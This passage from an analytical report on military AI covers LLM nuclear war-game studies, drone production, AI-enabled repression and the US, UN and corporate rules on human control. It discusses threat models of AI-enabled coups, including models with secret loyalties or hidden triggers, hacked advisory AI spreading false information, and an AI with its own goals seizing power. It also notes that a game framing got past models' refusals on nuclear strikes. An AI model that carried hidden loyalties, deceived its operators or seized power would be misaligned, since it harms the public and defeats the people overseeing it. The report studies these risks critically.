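| At least one side made a nuclear signal | 100% (21 games) |
| Both sides made one | 95% (20 games) |
| At least one side reached the level that Payne calls "tactical use", or went higher | 95% (20 games) |
| At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went higher | 76% (16 games) |

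The mildest nuclear signal was an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". The figure for tactical use is more serious but may be too high, because two of the options above that level were only threats, to destroy cities or to launch a final strike. A model that made such a threat without firing anything would seem to count towards the figure. The game also included random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and at least one happened in 86 per cent of games.

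Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that happened after GPT-5.2 chose less extreme action. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

Payne also found that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testing it only without time pressure would have made it look much safer than it was.

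The rules help explain these results, however. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and it won the game by gaining enough territory. The rules counted damage to armed forces but not civilian deaths. Some scenarios also put strong pressure on the models to escalate. One told them that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that launches after reading this may be following instructions more than showing a tendency toward war. The scenarios with deadlines were also generally more desperate, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines and desperation.

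### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne's models made the decisions themselves, but in any likely use a person would ask a model for advice and then decide. Jensen and colleagues tested something closer to this. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about a crisis or war, and eight models recommended a course of action for a real country, such as Pakistan or the United States. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The researchers asked every model each question five times.

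Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about a crisis, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

These results seem to contradict Payne's partly because Payne counted whole games. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 per cent of games would include at least one such attack. The rest of the difference probably comes from Payne's rules, opponent and more dramatic scenarios.

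The advice was also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This matters if officials keep asking until they get the answer they want. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time when asked a particular question, an official who asks it five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

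The models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

A model's advice can depend on the language and framing of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. War games may therefore exaggerate how readily a model would give such advice to an official who asked directly. However, an official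 could easily get around a refusal by presenting the decision as part of a game.

Some of these tendencies are easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera's game with one small model. Making the model's answers less random cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times per ten games. The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

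That conclusion is too strong for a test of one small model, and an official who wanted aggressive advice could presumably get it just as easily. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost to every other model it faced, and leaders might soon stop listening to a model with that record.

None of these studies tested how a person decides after receiving a model's advice, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. A leader might reject a reckless recommendation at once, or already be considering something worse. The experiments on automation bias do not settle how a leader would respond, because identifying an aircraft has a right answer, unlike most decisions about whether to threaten a nuclear power.

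Advice to threaten seems more dangerous in practice than advice to attack. Almost any leader would hesitate to follow a recommendation to use nuclear weapons, but a threat kills nobody, and leaders have made such threats before. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that so readily suggest threats could help normalize them. A threat also gives the other side reason to think an attack is coming. If that side's leaders believed they could destroy most of the enemy's weapons, as in the example above, a rise in their estimate of the chance of an attack from 10 to 25 per cent would be enough to make striking first look sensible.

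## Mass killing and seizure of power by people in full control

Nobody would want a nuclear war that began with a false alarm or bad advice, but governments have also killed huge numbers of people on purpose. Full human control of military AI does not prevent such killing, because a system that does exactly what its operators intend will help them carry it out.

History contradicts the scale premise as worded. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979 and caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million people through executions, starvation and forced labour. They stayed in command throughout and had no new weapon. The relevant question is whether AI makes such crimes easier, either by giving governments a cheaper way to kill or by reducing the number of people whose help a ruler needs.

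### Why drones looked too scarce to kill a million people

Some campaigners call swarms of small armed drones a potential weapon of mass destruction. Maas and colleagues concluded in 2023 that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to kill a million people soon, based partly on cost and partly on supply.

They discuss a cost estimate by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against autonomous weapons. Aguirre assumed that a small armed drone could cost as little as $100 and that half the drones would succeed. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones costing $20 million, which Aguirre doubled to $40 million to allow for transport.

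Forty million dollars is very little for a drone weapon that could kill 100,000 people, but a state with nuclear weapons can kill more with a single warhead at a similar price. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. They thought drones might still appeal to states that could not get nuclear material.

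They cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. They inferred that armies would struggle to get enough armed drones to cause a global catastrophe. They thought it would be even harder for terrorist groups, which would have to prepare in secret.

Maas and colleagues also gave reasons why they might be wrong. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, so converting the whole commercial industry could make an attack on that scale feasible. States that saw drones as decisive against an equally strong enemy might also expand production quickly. The US Navy was already discussing defences against "super swarms" of up to a million drones.

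### Two thousand attack drones in three hours

States did expand drone production quickly. In July 2026, Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts' estimates are lower, at about 4 million in 2025 and 5 or 6 million in 2026 (TechRadar, *More than any other country in the world*).

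Estimates for Russia vary even more. *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* reports a claim by Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, that Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV (first-person view) drones in 2026. Pilots steer these drones using live video from the drone. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of only 1.2 to 1.8 million Russian drones a year. Most of these numbers come from Ukrainian officials, who are asking allies for money to build more drones.

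Even by the lowest figures, the two countries together make more than six million drones a year. At that rate, they make 2,000 drones in about three hours, which is the number of attack drones in the Janes forecast for the whole world over a decade.

The comparison is a little unfair to Janes, because its forecast seems to have covered large reusable aircraft, the kind that The Guardian's *Killer drones* (2019) described as able to loiter over a war zone for 16 to 20 hours. Most of the drones in Ukraine are small and fly once. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* still counts the large ones separately. Janes may have been roughly right about large drones, but its forecast was a bad guide to how many small ones armies could get.

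Output is still growing. Drone deliveries to the Ukrainian state by October 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. (The headline exaggerates, because 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 per cent, and deliveries are not the same as production.)

The supply argument has therefore failed. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones, less than a third of what Ukraine and Russia make in a year. Ukraine has built millions of drones at prices that start at about $400, although the researcher Alexey Turchin suggested that drones might have to cost less than $1 each before states could build fleets that large.

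### What still stands in the way

Aguirre's assumption that half the drones succeed is hard to reconcile with Russian attacks on Ukrainian cities. In one night in June 2026, Russia launched 656 long-range drones and 73 missiles. By the Ukrainian count in Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026), 33 of the drones (5 per cent) and 33 of the missiles (45 per cent) hit something. The attack killed at least 22 civilians. At a 5 per cent success rate, Aguirre's calculation would require 20 million drones to kill a million people, more than Russia and Ukraine make in a year even on the highest figures.

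Ukraine has had years of practice at shooting drones down, however, and a country without such defences would do much worse.

Delivery is also a serious obstacle, because nearly all the drones in the large production figures have a short range and somebody has to bring them close to the victims. Russia makes just over 400 long-range drones a day, or about 150,000 a year, according to UNN's *Russia overfulfilled state order for long-range drones, producing over 400 UAVs daily*.

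Most drones also need pilots, although AI guidance makes the last part of the flight easier. Russia plans to expand its drone forces from 101,000 to 165,500 people by the end of 2026 and has cut operator training from three months to two, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów*. A swarm that picked its own victims would need far fewer people, but it would not be human-operated.

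The nine states with nuclear weapons can already kill millions of people much faster than any drone fleet could. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare whom Maas and colleagues quote, thinks drone swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most modern nuclear weapons.

### How many people drones have killed

Short-range drones killed 577 of the 2,514 civilians killed by weapons in Ukraine in 2025, according to UN figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *UN Human Rights Mission* (2026). They killed another 418 in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as in the first half of 2025, according to Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026).

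These numbers are tiny compared with the millions of drones, but that does not mean drones are bad at killing civilians. Both armies aim mostly at soldiers and equipment, and both deny targeting civilians. Many people have also fled, and Danielle Bell, who heads the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine, says drones have made many areas near the front "effectively uninhabitable".

Drones in Ukraine kill far more soldiers than civilians. UNN reports Ukraine's claim that its drones "eliminated" more than 33,000 Russians in December 2025. At that rate, the count would pass a million in about two and a half years. But December was a record month, the count is Ukraine's own, and "eliminated" may include the badly wounded. Piloted drones could plausibly contribute to a million deaths in a long war between large countries. Artillery did the same in the First World War, so it is unclear whether drones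 raise the total or just replace other weapons.

Delivery and air defence are much smaller obstacles when a government attacks people it already rules. Its army can transport the drones to a town by road, and the victims have no means of shooting them down. Maas and colleagues name genocide and mass repression at home as uses of autonomous weapons that need more research.

Such a government could also use older weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes, clubs and guns murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that roughly 200,000 people took part. A cheaper weapon would not have made much difference there, but one that needs fewer willing people might matter a great deal to a future government whose citizens would not help it kill.

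### Soldiers who refuse

Ruling people against their will takes a lot of staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and around 180,000 informers in a country of about 16 million. Analysts had to read letters and listen to telephone calls. Police had to make arrests, and soldiers had to be willing to shoot if crowds still filled the streets.

Troops sometimes refuse orders to attack civilians. Units that refused to fire on protesters helped to bring down dictators in Tunisia in 2011 and Sudan in 2019, according to an article from the University of Notre Dame (2021). The Tunisian case is less certain than people often assume, and Dawson College's *Changing Sides Doesn't Always Make for Transformation* (2017) says only that commanders "allegedly" refused. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building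 where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance to a coup, and the coup collapsed within days.

Other refusals have failed. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government jailed him and his troops went in under other officers. In Myanmar, soldiers carried out the repression that followed the 2021 coup.

People can also resist without openly refusing, for example by searching a house carelessly or losing a file. Dawson College quotes the Serbian activist Ivan Marovic as saying that incompetence is harder to punish than insubordination.

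Rulers have good reason to worry that their security forces will disobey. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, report that a non-violent campaign is much more likely to succeed if the security forces defect, even if only by doing nothing. But brutal repression can end such a campaign quickly, so a ruler whose forces will obey has a lot to gain from using them.

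The chance that soldiers will refuse to shoot protesters may matter even before they are ordered to. Cebul and Grewal (2022) argue in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* that activists treat conscription as a sign that soldiers will not fire on them, which makes protest more likely. If this argument is right, people facing machines instead of soldiers might never start protesting.

Suppose a plot needs 20 officers to obey, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only 12 per cent. If machines cut the number needed to three, the chance rises to 73 per cent. In reality, officers watch each other, so one refusal can lead to many. A plot may also survive a few refusals. But a ruler who needs fewer people can choose them more carefully.

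### What AI already does for governments

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its population comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with records of local police purchases. In the three months after an episode of unrest, police bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to tell whether the software worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with a lot of it may have more protests even if it prevents some. Some weather makes protests more likely, and governments can't control when it occurs, so Beraja and colleagues compared how much this weather raised unrest in places with more and less police AI. A large but ordinary difference in the amount of AI (one standard deviation) reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The same difference in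 AI and cameras combined reduced it by half. AI that other departments had bought made no such difference.

Beraja and colleagues also found that police hiring was significantly lower a year after a force bought the software, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrolling. This is the closest to direct evidence that AI reduces the number of people a government needs to keep order. But it only shows that police forces hired fewer people, not that they became small. Beraja and colleagues also do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

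Russian police have used a face-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro to identify people who had joined earlier anti-government protests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. The article describes a study, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares systems from different kinds of regime. It finds that the features that help authoritarian practices, such as centralised data and weak oversight, do not depend on the type of regime or on very accurate or advanced AI.

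One of its examples is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly lists suspected militants as targets. Any government with good data on its citizens could draw up a similar list of opponents, and it might tolerate errors if its aim was to frighten people.

So governments already use AI to find people and put them on lists. They still rely on people to arrest or shoot them.

### The argument for AI-enabled coups

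Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this last dependence could disappear too. The argument has five premises:

1. **Power depends on cooperation.** Today even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey.
2. **AI will be able to replace those people.** The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, as well as robots that can fully replace soldiers.
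3. **Armies and governments will put it to use.** They will be cautious at first, but competition or a crisis will hurry them. A plotter would not need the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.
4. **A few people will command it.** A head of state could insist that military AI obey presidential orders. The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, and have each generation of AI pass it on to the next. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to hack into an army's machines or secretly build its own.
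5. **Nobody will stop them in time.** Outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting. Strikes lose their force if AI can do the strikers' work.

If all five are true, a small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy.

The cases of refusal support the first premise well. The second was a forecast in April 2025, when the report said that its argument needed AI far more capable than any that existed. AI has become much better at intellectual work since then, but robots cannot yet do everything a soldier does. The third is plausible in wartime, but armed forces have been slow to adopt autonomous weapons, so it may take longer to come true than the report suggests.

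The fourth premise combines several different dangers. A leader could demand obedience from military software without any new science, as long as opposition was weak. Building a secret loyalty into the software is more speculative. Researchers have trained models to hide an aim until a signal appears, but Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly forecasts a dictator building a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots to suppress uprisings. It also points out that an attacker who hacks an automated army gains control of it rather than just disabling it.

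Most of these routes require autonomous weapons, but Forethought describes two that do not. In the first, an elected leader uses cheap AI labour to watch opponents and selectively enforce laws against them. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and AI could remove that limit without anyone breaking the law.

In the second scenario, officers plotting a coup hack into an AI system that the whole army uses for advice, and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This could work because coups often succeed by looking inevitable, which discourages people from resisting. Maven is already so widely used that many people could see the same false information at once. But soldiers would still have telephones and television, and might find out the truth within hours.

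### Objections to the coup argument

Machines have not yet reduced the number of people an army needs. Russia plans to have almost 210,000 people in its drone forces by 2030, according to UNN. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. But such machines still mostly need crews, who could refuse an order to fire on their fellow citizens.

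This is a strong objection to claims about the present but is weaker as a forecast, because a coup does not need the whole army. Suppose seizing a capital once took 1,500 soldiers, and drones let each soldier do the work of five. The plotters would need only 300, whom they could select for loyalty.

A more hopeful objection is that military AI could be built to follow the law. Forethought itself recommends training it to refuse illegal orders, dividing control so that no one person commands enough of it for a coup, and buying it from several suppliers. In principle, such a system could be a better safeguard than a soldier, since the threat of prison would not pressure it to obey an illegal order.

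However, armies want weapons that obey. Forethought notes that today's military AI follows instructions and leaves the operator responsible for staying within the law. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a machine that controls dangerous weapons could ever be allowed to disobey, and suggest that if not, perhaps nobody should build it. They add that countries might be wise to insist that their enemies keep people in control, because people can show compassion.

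A government that buys a military AI system can influence what the system will refuse to do. Forethought argues that a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself, but it can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Procurement rules would probably do more to stop an ambitious general or company director than to stop a head of state who controls procurement.

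Dictatorships have also lasted a long time without AI, so AI is not necessary for a society to lose its self-government. The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for about seventy years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948.

Dictators without AI depend on insiders who can turn against them. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. If AI let rulers do without those insiders, dictatorships might last much longer, even if they became no more common. There is no direct evidence for this yet, since no ruler has tried to replace insiders with AI.

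*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because machines can only imitate loyalty and AI may leave many citizens unemployed and angry at the government. The point about unemployment is plausible, but a ruler with reliable machines may not care whether their loyalty is sincere.

Reliability is the harder problem for such a ruler. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post summarizing Forethought's argument, points out that a plotter would have to trust the AI and would have few people left to check it. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup could give it an easy way to take power from people who began in full control.

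*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent loss of self-government. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. Forethought offers an explanation for a future in which machines have replaced soldiers and officials. Today's systems are much harder to explain this way, because courts and elections can still remove leaders in many countries, and soldiers everywhere can still refuse to shoot. The evidence from China shows that AI can make protests rarer, but not that it makes soldiers or police more willing to fire on people who still protest.

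## Whether rules on human control reduce the risk

Governments have mostly responded to these dangers by promising to keep people in control. The promises range from a detailed American directive to a single sentence that two presidents agreed on. They can reduce the risk only if they cover the systems that create it, and if somebody notices and acts when officials break them.

### Directive 3000.09

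The Pentagon issued its main rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate", and Steckler calls the policy "loose by design". It also does not require a person to approve each attack. US officials say that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. A fully autonomous weapon can therefore comply with the directive.

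The checks depend on the type of weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, need no special approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates this category with having a person in the loop. Most weapons that select their own targets need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. There is also an exception for supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships by shooting at objects such as missiles.

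All of these weapons, including the semi-autonomous ones, must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break it off or prompt an operator for input.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies Directive 3000.09. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review it requires. Congress has since demanded an annual report on approvals and notice of any waiver, which gives lawmakers some means of checking. The public still does not know whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

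The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, including Maven and the chatbots on GenAI.mil. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software behind the kill chain as a weapon system, which would require Maven to meet the directive's testing standards. But the directive also requires a new senior review when an autonomous weapon's algorithms change substantially, and Maven's engineers have retrained its algorithms overnight during a war. If that rule applied to Maven, three senior officials could not review every update, so the Pentagon would need a quicker check for small changes and a clear definition of a substantial one.

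In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, a problem the 2023 version does not address.

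### Voluntary promises

The United States also proposed an international code, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Unlike the directive, it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It asks countries to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and resist automation bias. But it is not legally binding, and nobody inspects whether countries comply.

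The first draft of the declaration also asked countries to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. The word "informing" would have mattered because AI is much more likely to give a president warnings and advice than to launch a weapon. The Biden administration adopted the draft's wording for American forces, including in a 2024 framework on AI and national security. Trump's June memorandum rescinded that framework, though a classified annex to the memorandum may contain a replacement.

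In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is one sentence in the record of a meeting, without definitions or inspections. It rules out an automatic launch, which few states seem to want. It does not mention the use of AI for early warning, tracking missile launchers or advising leaders.

The statement may still be a useful start. Kritski and Almeida (2026) report in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that American and Chinese officials met again in May 2026 to discuss AI. They see the fact that rivals are talking about it at all as a sign of how serious the danger is. They also observe that each government worries that its own restraint would help the other.

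Successive summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, have produced longer documents with less support from the most powerful countries. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

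*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) finds that the summits and the UN talks have both struggled to agree on useful definitions. Proposals often apply only to "full autonomy", and one influential definition covers only weapons that expand their own abilities beyond what people expected. These definitions exclude nearly everything armies use today.

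Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest defining the systems by what they do, whether or not a person supervises them. A system would need closer oversight if it relies on machine learning that could fail in ways specific to AI and also helps choose targets or advises on lethal force. Their list of existing systems includes Maven and Lavender. A general chatbot that an intelligence analyst uses to read a cargo manifest is harder to classify, because the analyst hasn't asked it whether to use force.

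### The UN talks

The main attempt at a treaty on autonomous weapons is the UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, after a conference in Geneva, its members gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

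A large majority of governments want to go further. In October, 163 countries in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations in Geneva, but the proposal failed. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that advocacy groups mostly blamed Russia and that the United States also wants fewer restrictions.

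The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. The resulting 1997 ban has saved many lives, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave it because they feared an invasion.

Even a binding treaty would probably not cover most human-operated systems. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. An army whose officers approve a machine's list of targets would already comply. A badly written treaty could encourage superficial approval, because the easiest way to comply would be to add a person who presses a button. To prevent this, a treaty would have to define effective control in a way inspectors could check.

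The Pentagon is also moving faster than the UN talks. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, about a year before the UN experts have to finish, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Officials plan to ask Congress for new powers, but they write in the memo that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

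### Anthropic's two limits

Companies can set their own limits, as Anthropic did when it barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they did not plan either use, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. They wanted contracts to allow "any lawful use".

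After Anthropic refused in late February 2026, the government moved to phase out Claude and designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar protections. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law. At that point Anthropic could work for other agencies while the case continued, but not on Pentagon contracts.

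The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to a year, and to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier that insists on limits now risks losing its government work, whatever the courts finally decide about Anthropic.

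A good argument for part of this policy is that a company that could switch off a targeting system during a war would have enormous power over an elected government. War on the Rocks reports that British policymakers have a similar fear about a "kill switch" in the American technology they rely on. But the memorandum may also make it harder for a company to withdraw a model after finding a dangerous fault in it.

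Both sides in the widely publicized dispute accepted that Claude could help prepare targets. Anthropic's limits did not cover the quality of human review, so they did not protect against an officer carelessly approving a bad recommendation.

### Would any rule have covered Minab or the Chinese ship?

The table applies each rule to the American strike on the school in Minab and to the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship's cargo. It also includes a Senate bill and the law of war.

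| Rule | Legal force | Minab strike | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon | Covers the missiles, not Maven | No |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| US-China statement | Voluntary | No | No |
| REAIM documents | Voluntary | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
| UN instrument | Not yet written | Probably not | No |
| Anthropic's limits | Contract | No | No |
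| Senate defence bill | Not yet law | Yes | Probably not |
| Law of war | Binding | Yes | Yes, on searching ships |

The Tomahawk missiles that hit the school worked as intended. They probably count as semi-autonomous weapons, since they flew to a target that people had selected. The directive requires anyone who authorises such weapons to act with appropriate care and obey the law of war, but it gives no instructions for checking the software and records that produced the target.

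The Political Declaration comes closest to covering both mistakes. If the United States had followed it fully, the analyst who relied on the chatbot would have had training on automation bias, and so would the officers who expected Maven to detect old records. But a country that ignores the declaration faces no penalty.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of these principles into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's phrase, and would have commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also apply the human-judgment standard to planning attacks and forbid the military to let AI decide on nuclear use, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports. Covering planning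 would close the gap in the directive for a case like Minab. But the bill does not explain what human judgment involves. Several people reviewed the Minab target, so the Pentagon could argue that the strike met the standard.

The law of war is the only one of these rules that both binds the United States and clearly covers the choice of target at Minab. It requires armies to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, whatever software they use, and UN investigators have found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces broke it. But the finding came months after the attack, too late to protect the children, and the United States has not accepted it. The law helps even less with the ship, because a navy in wartime may search a neutral merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a false intelligence report can appear to provide them.

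A more specific internal rule might have prevented either mistake. The Pentagon could require a fresh image before anyone attacks a site whose record is more than a year old. It could also require analysts to label chatbot-produced intelligence and check it against the original documents before anyone sends armed troops. Neither rule would be enough by itself, since commanders reportedly set aside warnings about old records before the Minab strike. Officers would have found it harder to waive a rule for hundreds of targets at once if they had to justify the waiver in writing to someone outside the operation.

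### Fewer people to apply the rules

The Pentagon has cut much of the staff who would apply such rules. Directive 3000.09 relies on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees test standards for autonomous weapons and approves the test plans of major programmes. In 2025 the Pentagon cut about three quarters of that office's staff, but the directive's testing requirements stayed the same. Steckler cites two former directors of the office who warned that new weapons could fail when troops most need them.

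By the time of the Minab strike, the Pentagon had also cut most of its specialists in reducing civilian harm. It had placed them in military commands under a plan it adopted after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Their job was to study the civilian surroundings of targets and guard against misidentification. The plan was not specifically about AI, but it was better suited to preventing a mistake like the Minab strike than any of the AI rules.

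KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps to follow the six principles in a 2021 Pentagon memo. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use.

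Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are more worrying. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, or about one person for every 100 projects. The auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other seven.

The White House does not say its policy abandons these checks. The June memorandum calls for reliable and controllable systems, new testing methods within 120 days and a test range for AI. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies to all AI in national security work, including decision-support systems. Testing could improve if agencies carry out the memorandum well. But the test range depends on money from Congress, and agencies will need people to use the new methods.

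### What inspectors can count

Supporters of international rules often point to nuclear arms control. Fujimoto and Benz argue that treaties reduced the danger of nuclear war by removing weapons that made both sides nervous. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other. It is harder to prove that destroying the missiles made war less likely.

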